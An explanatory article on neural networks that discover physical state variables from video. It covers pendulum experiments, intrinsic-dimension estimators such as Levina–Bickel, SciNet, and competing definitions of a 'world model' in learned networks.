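# Discovering physical variables from raw observation with neural networks, and what it shows about learned world models

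## State variables, causal variables and world models

Physicists describe a moving system by a few quantities, such as positions, speeds or temperatures, and write its laws as relations among them. Computer programs have recovered laws from data since the 1970s, but Kramer (2022) points out in *Learning state variables for physical systems* that people usually supplied them with measurements of variables already chosen. A newer line of research uses neural networks to make part of that choice. Researchers give a network video or sensor readings without specifying what to measure, then look inside it for a short list of numbers that describes the system.

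The same question comes up for networks that nobody designed to discover physical variables. A network trained only to predict the next frames of a video may or may not learn to represent the speed of a ball in its internal activations. People use the term "world model" in different senses, but they usually mean that the network does represent such variables, or that it does something more demanding.

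### A film of a pendulum

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, Columbia University, 2021) introduces the problem with a video of a rigid arm swinging from a fixed pivot. Each frame has 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers in total. But only two numbers are needed to describe the pendulum's state: the arm's angle θ and its angular velocity θ̇, the rate at which the angle changes. Given these two numbers and the constants (the arm's length, its mass and the strength of gravity), the laws of mechanics determine how the arm will move next.

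A single frame has far more pixel values than are needed to describe the system's state, but it doesn't show velocity. However sharp the image, an arm ten degrees to the right of vertical looks the same whether it is rising or falling. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) tested whether motion could be recovered from single frames of rendered videos of rolling and thrown balls. Simple models trained to estimate speed or gravitational acceleration from one frame's pixels did no better than chance. Two frames a known interval apart supply most of the missing information, because the change in angle divided by the interval approximates the velocity. Chen and colleagues feed their network pairs of frames.

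State variables are a set of quantities that determine a system's condition completely and without redundancy, so that its next state follows from them. For the pendulum, the angle alone is not complete. The angle, the velocity and the height of the arm's tip are complete but redundant, because the height follows from the angle. A system's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of independent variables needed to describe its state completely. It is two for the pendulum and four for a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first.

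### Why the choice is not unique

The pendulum fixes how many variables a description needs, but it does not fix which ones. Let τ be one second, and define

u = θ + τθ̇,  v = θ − τθ̇.

The angle is (u + v)/2 and the velocity is (u − v)/(2τ), so u and v predict the film exactly as well as the angle and velocity do. The film therefore provides no evidence against using u and v, even though no textbook would.

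MIT OpenCourseWare's *Choice of State Variables* works through a similar case, a mass on a spring. Its state variables can be the spring's displacement and the mass's momentum, or the spring's force and the mass's velocity. A constant invertible matrix converts one pair into the other, which changes the equations of motion but not the oscillation frequency, √(k/m) for stiffness k and mass m. There are infinitely many such matrices, so there are infinitely many sets of state variables. Every set needs at least two variables, because the spring and the mass store energy independently and solving the equations requires two starting values.

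A network that learns from film alone therefore need not learn angle and velocity as its variables. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported in its press release on the work of Chen and colleagues that the program found the same number of variables on every restart, but different variables each time. Kramer adds that such variables have no units and that an expert must still interpret them. Researchers who work on identifiability look for data and assumptions that would determine one set of variables, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

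Still, not every pair of quantities will do. The recoding must be invertible, and one example in circulation fails that condition. Chen and colleagues write that the kinetic and potential energies of the arm could serve as an alternative set of state variables for the pendulum, and Advanced Science News' *Artificial physicist to unravel the laws of nature* (2022) repeats the suggestion. For an arm of length l with its mass m concentrated at the tip, and gravitational acceleration g, the two energies are

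T = ½ml²θ̇²,  V = mgl(1 − cos θ).

The kinetic energy T depends on the square of the velocity, and the potential energy V depends on the cosine of θ, which is the same for θ and −θ. So T and V don't determine the sign of the angle or the velocity, and up to four different states can share the same pair of energies. For example, an arm ten degrees to the right and climbing has the same energies as one at the same angle falling at the same speed, but a moment later V has risen for the first arm and dropped for the second. The current values of T and V therefore aren't enough to predict their next values or the next frame of the film.

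The suggestion holds locally, because the energies work as coordinates while the arm stays on one side and keeps moving in one direction. To describe a full swing, they would need to be supplemented with the signs of the angle and the velocity. In each full swing, the angle changes sign twice, as the arm passes through the bottom, and the velocity changes sign twice, at the turning points. The mistake does not affect the experiments of Chen and colleagues, whose method does not rely on it, but it means that two familiar and physically meaningful quantities can fail to be state variables even when their number is exactly right.

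### Causal variables

Suppose a distant lamp casts the arm's shadow on the wall behind it. As long as the swings stay below ninety degrees, each angle of the arm corresponds to one position of the shadow. The shadow's position and speed can therefore serve as state variables, and a network could predict the whole film from them. But moving the lamp shifts the shadow without affecting the arm's swing, whereas pushing the arm also moves the shadow.

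A causal variable is a quantity that one could change by itself, with definite effects on other quantities. The arm's angle qualifies, but the shadow's position is not a causal variable for the arm, since moving the shadow would not move the arm. The variables u and v also seem unlikely to qualify, because an experimenter could raise u without changing v only by altering the angle and the velocity together in a fixed proportion. Some causal variables are not state variables of the film. A shorter arm would swing faster, but the arm's length never varies in a film of one pendulum, so a description of the changing state can omit it.

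Prediction alone cannot distinguish the arm from its shadow if the lamp never moves. An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one variable of the physical system, can tell them apart. *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* compares a network trained on recorded data to someone with a laboratory notebook but no access to the laboratory. The notebook may contain experiments, but someone else chose which variables to change.

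### Looking inside a network

An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses the input to a short list of numbers, called the latent vector. The decoder uses that vector to reconstruct the input or, in the variant that Chen and colleagues use, to predict the next frames. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that the first "world models" system used a latent vector of 32 numbers for each frame of a video game. Because the decoder receives only the latent vector, accurate prediction implies that the vector carries enough information about the state. But each number need not correspond to one physical quantity, so a pendulum's angle might be spread across the whole vector.

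To predict more than one step ahead, researchers feed each prediction back in as the next input, producing a sequence called a rollout. Small errors accumulate over the sequence, so a rollout is a harsher test than a single-step prediction.

Many networks have no such narrow layer. They pass the input through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer computes are its activations. To test whether the activations contain a known quantity, such as a ball's speed, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts the quantity from the activations. Training a probe requires the quantity's true values, which is why so many of these studies use simulated scenes.

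In steering, researchers change a network's activations in a chosen direction while it is running and observe how its output changes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a well-known 2017 example, a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. Holding that neuron at zero made the network write negative continuations, and holding it at one made it write positive ones.

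Researchers describe the results of steering as "causal", which invites confusion with causal variables in the sense above. Steering shows dependencies inside the network, which can differ from the dependencies in the world that an intervention on the physical system would show. Suppose a network had learned to predict the arm's position from its shadow. Changing the network's internal representation of the shadow would change the predicted position, even though moving the real shadow would not move the real arm.

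### Four claims about one network

Suppose a network predicts pendulum films well. Four different claims are then in the offing, and discussions of world models often run them together.

| Claim | What it says of the pendulum network | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Its predicted frames match the film | Comparison with real frames, over one step and over rollouts |
| Encoding | Its activations contain the angular velocity in readable form | A probe recovers the velocity on films left out of the probe's training |
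| Use | It computes the next frame from that encoded velocity | Steering the encoded velocity changes the predicted motion to match |
| Transfer | It carries the angle and velocity over to a new task, such as estimating the tension in the arm | After a few examples of the new task, its answers elsewhere depend on angle and velocity alone |

Accurate prediction does not prove that a program has encoded a model of what it predicts. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program is perfectly accurate, but it would be odd to say that it has a model of the game. The example has less force for a film of a chaotic system, because no table could be large enough, but the logical point still holds.

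A theorem by Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity contain the full state of a system with n state variables, in encoded form. For the pendulum, that means five readings. A probe that finds the state inside a network trained on such readings may therefore succeed only because the input already contained it, so researchers also need to try the same kind of probe on the raw input.

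A network may also encode a variable that it never uses. Li and colleagues imagine activations split into two parts, where one part encodes the state and all later computation uses the other. A probe would decode the state, but steering it would have no effect. Kneifl and colleagues therefore treat decoding as evidence of correlation and steering as the test of use. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed video generators for physical information, and they caution that a successful linear probe does not imply that the model represents physical laws. For example, a network might encode the right velocity but apply the wrong rule to it.

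Even if a network computes the next frame from the velocity, its rules for doing so may not transfer beyond the swings in its training films. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately but found that it did not apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks. They also argue that when several descriptions of the state are readable from the activations, an ordinary probe cannot show which of them the network uses. Their own test avoids this problem by examining only behaviour, so it cannot show where or how a network holds the state.

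### Definitions of "world model"

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is, with some authors treating it mainly as a way to understand the present situation and others mainly as a way to predict. Three published definitions show how much depends on this choice.

The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) defines a world model as a system that estimates how the task-relevant parts of the surroundings will evolve and, in robotics, how they will evolve when the robot acts on them. Under this definition, even an image encoder with rich activations is not a world model unless it is paired with a predictor. The definition does not require the system to encode any particular variable.

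Li and colleagues start from encoding. Let w be a state of the world, α the process of observation (here the camera), and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, for instance a linear one, satisfies

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as the angle and velocity of the arm. In practice they accept a good approximation. They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function reads φ(w) directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none reads it from the output, so a network trained to report the angle gets no credit for encoding the angle. It is "causal" if it also determines some aspect of the output, which is the claim of use. Transfer does not figure among the conditions, and Li and colleagues leave the effects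 of actions to future work.

Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of possible states together with a mapping φ that assigns a state to each input x. They judge whether a network has learned one by how it transfers to new tasks. They adapt the network to small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state, y = g(φ(x)), where g here stands for the new task's rule, and examine how it extrapolates. The network should give the same answer for two pendulum clips that end in the same state, and typically different answers for clips that end in different states. This definition of having learned a world model does not depend on the network's activations.

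A network can easily satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. The orbit predictor of Vafa and colleagues meets the predictive requirement for the motion of planets but fails the definition they propose themselves. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) object that the term "world model" is often vague, and they add a further condition by reserving it for "causal abstractions" that capture why the next state follows. Under this definition, it matters whether a network fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions or computes the force on the planet, even if both methods give the same next position.

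## Recording a system and counting its variables

Before asking whether a network has found a system's state variables, it helps to know how many there are. Chen and colleagues count them in a separate step. They first train a network to predict video of the system, giving its latent vector far more dimensions than the system needs, and then measure the dimension of the set of latent vectors that the video produces. They released a preprint in 2021 and published the work in *Nature Computational Science* as *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022).

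### The nine systems

Five of the nine systems are real. Chen and colleagues mounted a commercial double pendulum against a laboratory wall, filmed it 100 times with an iPhone at 240 frames per second, and kept eleven seconds of each recording. They reduced the rate to 60 frames per second so successive frames would differ visibly. There are 23 recordings of the swing stick, an ornament with two jointed arms, and 27 of the air dancer, a 30-centimetre model of the fan-blown figures outside car dealerships. Each lasts about two and a half minutes. The lava lamp and fire footage each come from a single YouTube video, about four hours at 2.5 frames per second for the lamp and one hour at 24 frames per second for the fire.

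They simulated the other four: a disc circling at constant speed, a single pendulum, an elastic double pendulum whose upper arm is a spring, and a reaction–diffusion system, in which two interacting quantities spread across a plane and form a spiral wave. Most of the known counts follow from mechanics. The disc has two variables, its position on the circle and its speed, because the speed differs from clip to clip. The elastic double pendulum has six: two angles, the stretch of the spring, and the rate of change of each. The equations for the spiral wave, however, govern values at every point of the plane, so no short list of variables could describe every state they allow. The listed count of two can only hold for the one spiral in the simulation.

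How a system is recorded affects the number of variables to find. The air dancer originally ran on a nine-volt battery, which blew the figure upright after a short time and also lost voltage quickly. The falling voltage would have been another variable affecting the motion. The team replaced the battery with a power supply fixed at 6.70 volts, which kept the voltage constant.

### Predicting the next pair of frames

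The input X at time t is a pair of successive frames, 98,304 numbers in all. The latent vector has 8,192 numbers in the main version and 64 in a smaller one. From it the decoder predicts the next pair, X̂, a time dt later. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise the squared error

‖X̂(t + dt) − X(t + dt)‖²,

averaged over the training film.

The network's predictions are good over one step. On the single pendulum, Chen and colleagues report an average error of 0.22 degrees in the arm's angle, against 0.67 for extending the last movement in a straight line and 10.09 for copying the input. On the double pendulum, the errors are 0.89 and 1.55 degrees for the two arms. They write that the network beats both baselines on both systems, but in their figures copying gives a smaller error in the single pendulum's energy, 0.10 joules against the network's 0.15. A simulated pendulum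 without friction keeps its energy, so an old frame has the right energy even when it has the wrong angle.

Shrinking the latent vector until prediction fails proved an unreliable way to count the variables, as Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) recount in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*. The reconstructed images deteriorate before the vector reaches the true size, so taking the smallest vector that still works would give too high a count.

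A small enough encoding does exist, despite the failure. Two numbers can represent every state of a pendulum without a discontinuity if they are the coordinates of a point in a plane, with the angle setting the point's direction from the centre and the velocity setting its distance. The failure seems to come from training. Huang (2023), in *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data*, points out that the training problem may have infinitely many best solutions, and that the size of the latent vector influences which of them training favours.

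The first autoencoder's latent vector stays large, and the number of variables is estimated from the shape of the set of points that the latent vectors form. This set can have fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. A second autoencoder does the compression once the number is estimated.

### From neighbours to a dimension

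To estimate the dimension of the cloud, Chen and colleagues use a method from statistics. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, start from how fast neighbours accumulate around a point. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of points within reach. On a surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. If n data points have density f near the point x, the number of them within distance r is roughly

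N(r) ≈ n f V(m) rᵐ,

where V(m) is the volume of a ball of radius one in m dimensions. The density affects how many neighbours there are, but only m affects the rate at which their number grows with r.

Let Tⱼ be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and let the k-th neighbour mark the edge of the neighbourhood. By the growth law, a point inside that edge lies within distance t of the centre with probability (t/Tₖ)ᵐ. Put t = Tₖe⁻ˢ, and the probability becomes e⁻ᵐˢ. The quantity ln(Tₖ/T), for a neighbour at distance T, therefore exceeds s with probability e⁻ᵐˢ. This is an exponential distribution, and its mean is 1/m. The average of these logarithms over the k − 1 inner neighbours estimates 1/m, and the reciprocal of the average estimates m:

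m̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with the sum running from j = 1 to k − 1.

Levina and Bickel derive the same formula by maximum likelihood. They note that the reciprocal of an average is slightly too high, and that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes this bias in large samples. The final estimate is the average of m̂(x) over all data points. In their experiments, they also average over k from 10 to 20.

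The preprint by Chen and colleagues omits a reciprocal from its formula for the number of variables. As printed, the formula would give about a half for a single pendulum and a quarter for a double one. The estimates they report are near 2 and 4.7, so they must have used the reciprocal in their calculations, and the error is only in the printed formula.

For example, on an evenly covered surface the number of neighbours within distance r grows as r², so the distance to the j-th neighbour is proportional to √j. With Tⱼ = √j and k = 20, the nineteen logarithms ½ ln(20/j) add up to 8.79. The k − 2 form then gives 18/8.79, or about 2.05, for a true dimension of 2, while the k − 1 form gives 2.16. In four dimensions the distances would be proportional to the fourth root of j, the sum would halve, and the k − 2 form would give 4.10.

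Distances to real neighbours are less regular, so the estimate varies from point to point. Levina and Bickel give its variance at a single point as m²/(k − 3), which for m = 2 and k = 20 means a standard deviation of about 0.49. An estimate from one point is therefore of little use, and the method has to average over a great many points.

### The estimates

Huang, a co-author of the original work, lists estimates for all nine systems, from both the raw images and the latent vectors. The team released its recordings as *Dataset for the paper titled Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2022), so others can repeat the count. Zhang and colleagues re-ran the original procedure on three random splits of the data. They also tried their own network, TIDE, which penalises latent variables that jump from frame to frame. They paired it with an estimator called DANCo, which uses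 the angles between neighbouring points as well as the distances.

| System | Known count | Raw images (Huang) | Latent vectors (Huang) | Original method re-run (Zhang and colleagues) | TIDE with DANCo (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 3.67 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 2 | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
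| Double pendulum | 4 | 7.08 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 11.47 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 7.55 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 8.09 | 7.57 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 7.99 | 7.89 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fire | unknown | 20.10 | 24.70 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

The raw images give an estimate of 3.65 for the single pendulum. The film is simulated and has no camera noise, so the error probably comes from measuring the distance between images pixel by pixel. Once two positions of a thin arm no longer overlap, their images differ by about the same amount whether the arms are twenty degrees apart or sixty. Distance between images therefore tracks the angle only over a very short range, and the neighbour count becomes inaccurate beyond it. The trained network largely removes the problem, lowering the estimate to 2.05 for the single pendulum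 and from 11.47 to 4.89 for the swing stick.

Levina and Bickel got a similar result for a video of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional path. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of one however much it bends, but their estimate was 3.1. They considered this reasonable because representing all the poses takes several basic images, such as front, back and profile. That argument concerns how many images one would have to add together, which is different from intrinsic dimension, so the extra two dimensions look more like an error of the kind seen in the pendulum images.

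For the double pendulum, Columbia Engineering quotes Hod Lipson, the laboratory's director, as saying that the team thought 4.7 was "close enough" to four. The result can depend on the choice of estimator. Chen and colleagues applied four others to the same latent vectors. All five agree closely on the single pendulum, with values from 2.00 to 2.05, but they range from 3.33 to 5.00 on the double pendulum and from 2.19 to 6.33 on the circling disc. All five give fewer than the true six variables for the elastic double pendulum.

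Across the six systems with known variable counts, Levina–Bickel's estimates differ from the true count by an average of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the next best method, MiND ML, and between 0.8 and 1.4 for the rest. On the swing stick, which has four variables, Levina–Bickel is the least accurate of the five methods. Chen's team calls the Levina–Bickel results robust and accurate on all six systems, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

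### Rounding to even numbers

Chen and colleagues round each estimate to the nearest even integer, reasoning that in mechanics every position has a corresponding velocity. This changes the result in three of the six known cases. Ordinary rounding would turn 4.71, 4.89 and 5.34 into five, which is wrong each time, while rounding to even numbers gives the correct counts of four, four and six. The swing stick result is only narrowly correct, because its estimate of 4.89 has a reported spread of ±0.33, which extends past five, and any estimate above five would have been rounded to six.

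Pairing positions with velocities is sound for pendulums. Temperatures have no such second variable, because the current temperatures already determine how fast each one will change. A lava lamp runs on heat, and a flame on heat and fuel, so the pairing rule has no clear justification for two of the three systems whose number of variables was unknown. Huang, Cho and Chen later rounded to the nearest integer instead in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024).

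Another approach avoids fractional estimates. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) describes networks with ten latent variables, more than any of the five systems tested needs. The count is the number that remain non-zero after training. For the double pendulum, four remain in both networks. But the method is meant for systems in which positions and velocities (or momenta) come in pairs, so it would not determine the number of variables for a flame.

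Rounding cannot correct an estimate that is too far off. Zhang and colleagues re-ran the original method on the elastic double pendulum, which has six variables, and obtained 4.46, which rounds to four under either rule.

### How far the counts for fire and the lava lamp can be checked

The published counts, rounded, were eight for the air dancer, eight for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire. No theory gives the true count for any of these systems, but estimates made in different ways can be compared, and they mostly disagree. A re-run by Zhang and colleagues gave about four for the air dancer, five for the lamp and ten for the fire. They fixed the latent vector at 64 numbers, but it is unclear whether that explains the lower counts. Columbia Engineering reported that the count stayed the same across restarts, but given this disagreement, that can hold at most for restarts with the same set-up.

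The two original estimates for fire, 20.10 from the raw images and 24.70 from the latent vectors, are also hard to reconcile. The encoder computes each latent vector from the images, and a smooth computation cannot increase the dimension of the data. At least one estimate must be wrong, unless the raw one came from single frames and the latent one from pairs.

Sample size is another reason for doubt. Suppose n frames fill a ball evenly in m dimensions. By the growth law, the twenty frames nearest the centre extend to a fraction (20/n)^(1/m) of the ball's radius. For the fire video, which has about 86,000 frames, that fraction would be a small 1.5 per cent in two dimensions, but it is 71 per cent in 24. For the lava lamp, with some 36,000 frames and eight dimensions, it is 39 per cent. The derivation assumed a ball small enough for the density to be constant inside it, and a ball that reaches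 most of the way across the data does not meet that condition. Levina and Bickel warn that high dimensions require very large samples and that estimates there come out too low.

I would therefore be wrong to read 24 as a property of fire.

The variable count describes, at best, one film of one fireplace, seen from one side at 128 × 128 pixels. Training with squared error further limits what the count covers. When the next frames are uncertain, the prediction with the smallest expected error is a blurred average of the possibilities, so training does little to make the network encode flame detail that it cannot predict.

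### How a count goes wrong

Noise usually raises the count. Camera noise changes every pixel independently, so at a small enough scale the frames spread out in as many directions as there are pixels. Levina and Bickel give the example of a noisy line, which looks one-dimensional from a distance and two-dimensional close up. In their simulation of strongly correlated data in five dimensions, 100 points look like a line, while 2,000 points fill the space around it. An estimate that rises when one uses fewer neighbours or more film is a telltale sign that noise is inflating the count.

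Having too few samples lowers the estimate, especially when the true dimension is high. As with noise, the estimate rises as the film gets longer, but here it should level off at the true value, whereas noise keeps raising it as the neighbourhoods shrink.

The formula also assumes that the data points are independent, but successive frames of a clip lie close together along a single path. If the frame rate is high and there are few clips, a frame's nearest neighbours may be just the frames before and after it, and the estimate falls towards one. Excluding neighbours from the same stretch of film reveals the error, because the estimate then rises sharply.

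A high frame rate also makes the two frames of a pair almost identical, so the velocity hardly shows in the difference between them and noise can hide it. If the frame rate is too low, an arm that makes a full turn between frames looks as if it had stood still, so states with different velocities produce the same pair. The variable count may still be right, since position and apparent velocity are two variables, but predictions will be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the state changes little between observations, and they name this assumption as a limitation of their method.

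The count covers only the states that the system visits on film. If someone released a frictionless pendulum from the same height in every clip, all its states would lie on one closed curve, and the correct count would be one. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by choosing random starting positions and velocities, but they could not do so for the YouTube videos. They cut the end of each recording of the real double pendulum, partly because the motion becomes more predictable as it loses energy, so their estimate describes the higher-energy motion. If adding clips with new starting conditions raises the count, the earlier clips covered too narrow a range of states.

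Anything else that varies in the picture, such as a slow change in brightness or a shaking tripod, also adds to the count. The same trimming removed the experimenters' own movements and small shifts in brightness from the double pendulum recordings. A simple control would be to film the apparatus at rest, when the pendulum contributes no variables and any that the estimator still finds come from the camera or the room.

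### Estimators and tests since 2025

Recent comparisons confirm how much dimension estimates depend on settings the user must choose. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) runs each estimator on twenty random samples from each of a set of artificial surfaces. It reports results for the best setting on each surface and for one setting that does reasonably well on most of them. Only the second kind of result helps much in predicting how an estimator will do on a lava lamp, because finding the best setting requires knowing the true dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) varies the neighbourhood size, the sample size, the number of measured coordinates, the curvature and the noise one at a time, mostly on a five-dimensional sphere.

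Correcting for curvature does not by itself solve the problem seen in the pendulum images. *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (2025) proposes estimators that account for curvature and reports that they often match or beat other estimators, particularly on small samples. It also finds that CA-PCA, another estimator that corrects for curvature, often substantially overestimates the dimension when the data have many more coordinates than true dimensions, and video is an extreme case of such data.

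*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) uses 24 artificial surfaces with 2,500 points each and adds five levels of noise to the same clean data, so any loss of accuracy must come from the noise. Its method combines distances with angles, but uses only distances when a first estimate of the dimension is five or lower, as it would be for most of the pendulum systems.

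Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, went back to the pendulum videos with a different idea. They ask how many numbers one must keep from the past in order to preserve what it reveals about the future. One encoder compresses two past frames, another compresses two future frames, and a small network learns to tell genuine past–future pairs from mismatched ones. The encoders have more outputs than necessary, and the count comes from how many directions their outputs share. If σᵢ are the singular values of the cross-covariance between the two sets of outputs, which measure the strength of each shared direction, the effective dimension is

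d = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ².

Four equal values with the rest at zero give a count of exactly four. With enough samples, the method recovers two variables for the single pendulum and four for the double pendulum, without rounding to even numbers. Gulati and colleagues report that about a hundred samples can be enough. They did not test the method on the fire, the lava lamp or the air dancer, where the older estimates disagree most.

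Their method also handles noise better. In tests on synthetic data, the Levina–Bickel estimate deteriorated sharply and drifted towards the number of measured coordinates, while theirs stayed at the true dimension. Noise that is independent in each frame can't help predict later frames, so it isn't part of the information that past and future share. A slow drift in brightness persists across frames, so the method would count it as a variable.

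## Extracting the variables

The number of variables in a system does not determine which variables to use, because many different sets describe the same motion equally well. An extraction procedure either uses whichever set training happens to produce or adds a criterion, such as favoring variables that vary independently, change smoothly or obey short equations. The criterion largely determines what the variables look like, and each criterion rests on an assumption about the system.

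### Variables that answer a question

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) introduces SciNet, a network modelled on a physicist who takes measurements, reduces them to a few numbers and later answers questions from those numbers alone. An encoder turns the observations into a latent vector. A decoder receives that vector and a question, such as where a particle will be at a given time, and produces an answer. Because the decoder never receives the observations, the latent vector has to carry everything in them that the answers depend on, but it can leave out the rest. An ordinary autoencoder is the special case in which the only question is what the input was.

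If a is the correct answer and â the network's, training minimises

‖â − a‖² − (β/2) Σᵢ (ln σᵢ² − μᵢ² − σᵢ²).

For each latent number i, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The second term is smallest when μᵢ is 0 and σᵢ is 1 for every input, which makes the latent number pure noise. A latent number therefore becomes informative only if it improves the answers by more than it adds to this penalty, which is weighted by β. The term also pushes the latent numbers towards statistical independence, so that the network stores different physical quantities in different latent numbers.

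Iten and colleagues tested SciNet on four simulated examples: a damped oscillation, a collision of two particles, small quantum systems, and the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. For the oscillation, the observations were fifty positions from five seconds of motion obeying

mẍ = −κx − bẋ.

The stiffness κ and the damping b varied between runs, and the question given to SciNet was a time up to ten seconds after the start. SciNet had three latent numbers and was trained on 95,000 simulated runs. Its predictions had a root-mean-square error below 2 per cent of the starting amplitude. One latent number varied almost linearly with b, another varied almost linearly with κ, and the third stayed nearly constant.

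κ and b stay fixed throughout a run, so neither is a state variable. Every run started from the same displacement and phase, and the question included the time, so the latent vector needed to hold only these two constants. If the starting positions had also varied, the same network would have needed more numbers. The variables SciNet extracts therefore depend on the questions and on what varies in the data, as well as on the system.

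Iten and colleagues describe the second quantity sometimes as the spring constant and sometimes as the frequency. The two are hard to tell apart in their data because, over the range they used, damping shifts the frequency by at most 2.5 per cent from √(κ/m), and that square root is nearly linear in κ.

The preference for independence also relies on the quantities varying independently in the data. They did here because the experimenters chose κ and b separately. If stiffer springs had also tended to be more heavily damped, the penalty would have favored representations that mix the two. Iten and colleagues leave such correlated cases to future work.

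In the planetary example, the preferred variables are those that change by a simple rule. The observations are the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and the network must predict both week by week. From one week to the next, it can change its two latent numbers only by adding a constant to each. The training data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering the lifetime of Copernicus.

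Seen from Earth, Mars periodically slows down, reverses and moves forward again. The simulation used circular orbits, so Earth and Mars advance at constant rates when seen from the Sun, about 6.9 and 3.7 degrees a week respectively. SciNet predicted the directions with an error below 0.4 per cent of a full turn, or about 1.4 degrees, and its latent numbers were linear combinations of the two Sun-centred angles.

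Iten and colleagues compare this with the conclusion Copernicus drew. The comparison fits the result but gives the network too much credit for reaching it, because the researchers supplied the rule that makes Sun-centred angles the answer. The rule also allows other answers. If two angles advance in equal steps, so do their sum and their difference, which is why the network found combinations of the angles instead of the angles themselves. Mars's real orbit is elliptical, so its Sun-centred angle does not advance evenly, and the same rule would instead favour the fraction of the orbital period that has elapsed.

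SciNet's inputs were positions, angles and measured probabilities, so people had already decided what to measure. Video removes that help.

### Compressing to the estimated number

Chen and colleagues start from pixels, and their second autoencoder has a single task. It takes the latent vector L that the first network computed from a pair of frames, compresses it to a vector V with exactly as many numbers as the rounded dimension estimate, and rebuilds L from V. With h_E as its encoder and h_D as its decoder, training minimises

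‖h_D(h_E(L)) − L‖²,

averaged over the film. The first network stays as it was. To predict the next frames, the researchers run the images through the first encoder, squeeze the result through V, and pass the rebuilt L to the first decoder. They call the numbers in V Neural State Variables.

The two-stage arrangement avoids the training failure that occurs when a single network has to compress images directly to two or four numbers. It also requires no prior knowledge of the equations, the units or the kind of system. On the single pendulum, it was much more accurate than a linear method. A small network trained on labelled examples recovered the arm's angle from two Neural State Variables with an average error of 6.15 degrees. The error was 19.99 degrees using the first two principal components of the 8,192-number latent vector, which are the two linear combinations that capture most of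 its variation.

The procedure assumes that the number of variables is right and that L contains the state. Beyond that, the loss is the same for every invertible recoding ρ of V, because applying ρ after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder leaves the rebuilt L unchanged. The recoding need not be continuous. It could cut the set of pendulum states into pieces and rearrange them, and a network can imitate such cuts with very steep functions.

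Zhang and colleagues plotted the Neural State Variables of a pendulum over a single video and found that they jump repeatedly while the arm swings smoothly. The variables still identify the state, but they have no meaningful rate of change, so one cannot write a differential equation for them.

### Smooth variables and a vector field

Huang and colleagues keep both autoencoders and add two terms to the loss of the second:

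w₁ · (reconstruction error) + β · (w₂ · S + w₃ · U).

Here S penalises jumps. In its simpler form it compares states two frames apart,

S = max(0, ‖V(t + 2Δt) − V(t)‖ − 2L₀),

so that V can move by up to L₀ per frame at no cost. The easiest way to satisfy S is to shrink all the states to a single point, which would destroy the information in V. The term U prevents this by measuring how far the encoded states are from filling the box [−1, 1]ᵈ evenly, where d is the number of variables. During training β rises from zero to one, stays there for a while and drops back, over and over, which helps the network out of poor solutions that satisfy one term at the expense of another.

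With smooth variables in hand, a further network F̂ can learn the rate of change at every state:

dV/dt = F̂(V).

This is a vector field, which assigns an arrow to each point of the state space showing where the system goes next. Huang and colleagues train it by integrating the equation from each state in a recording and comparing the result with the states that followed, giving more weight to the near future. Fitting the arrows directly to the differences between successive frames worked about as well over short times but much worse over long ones.

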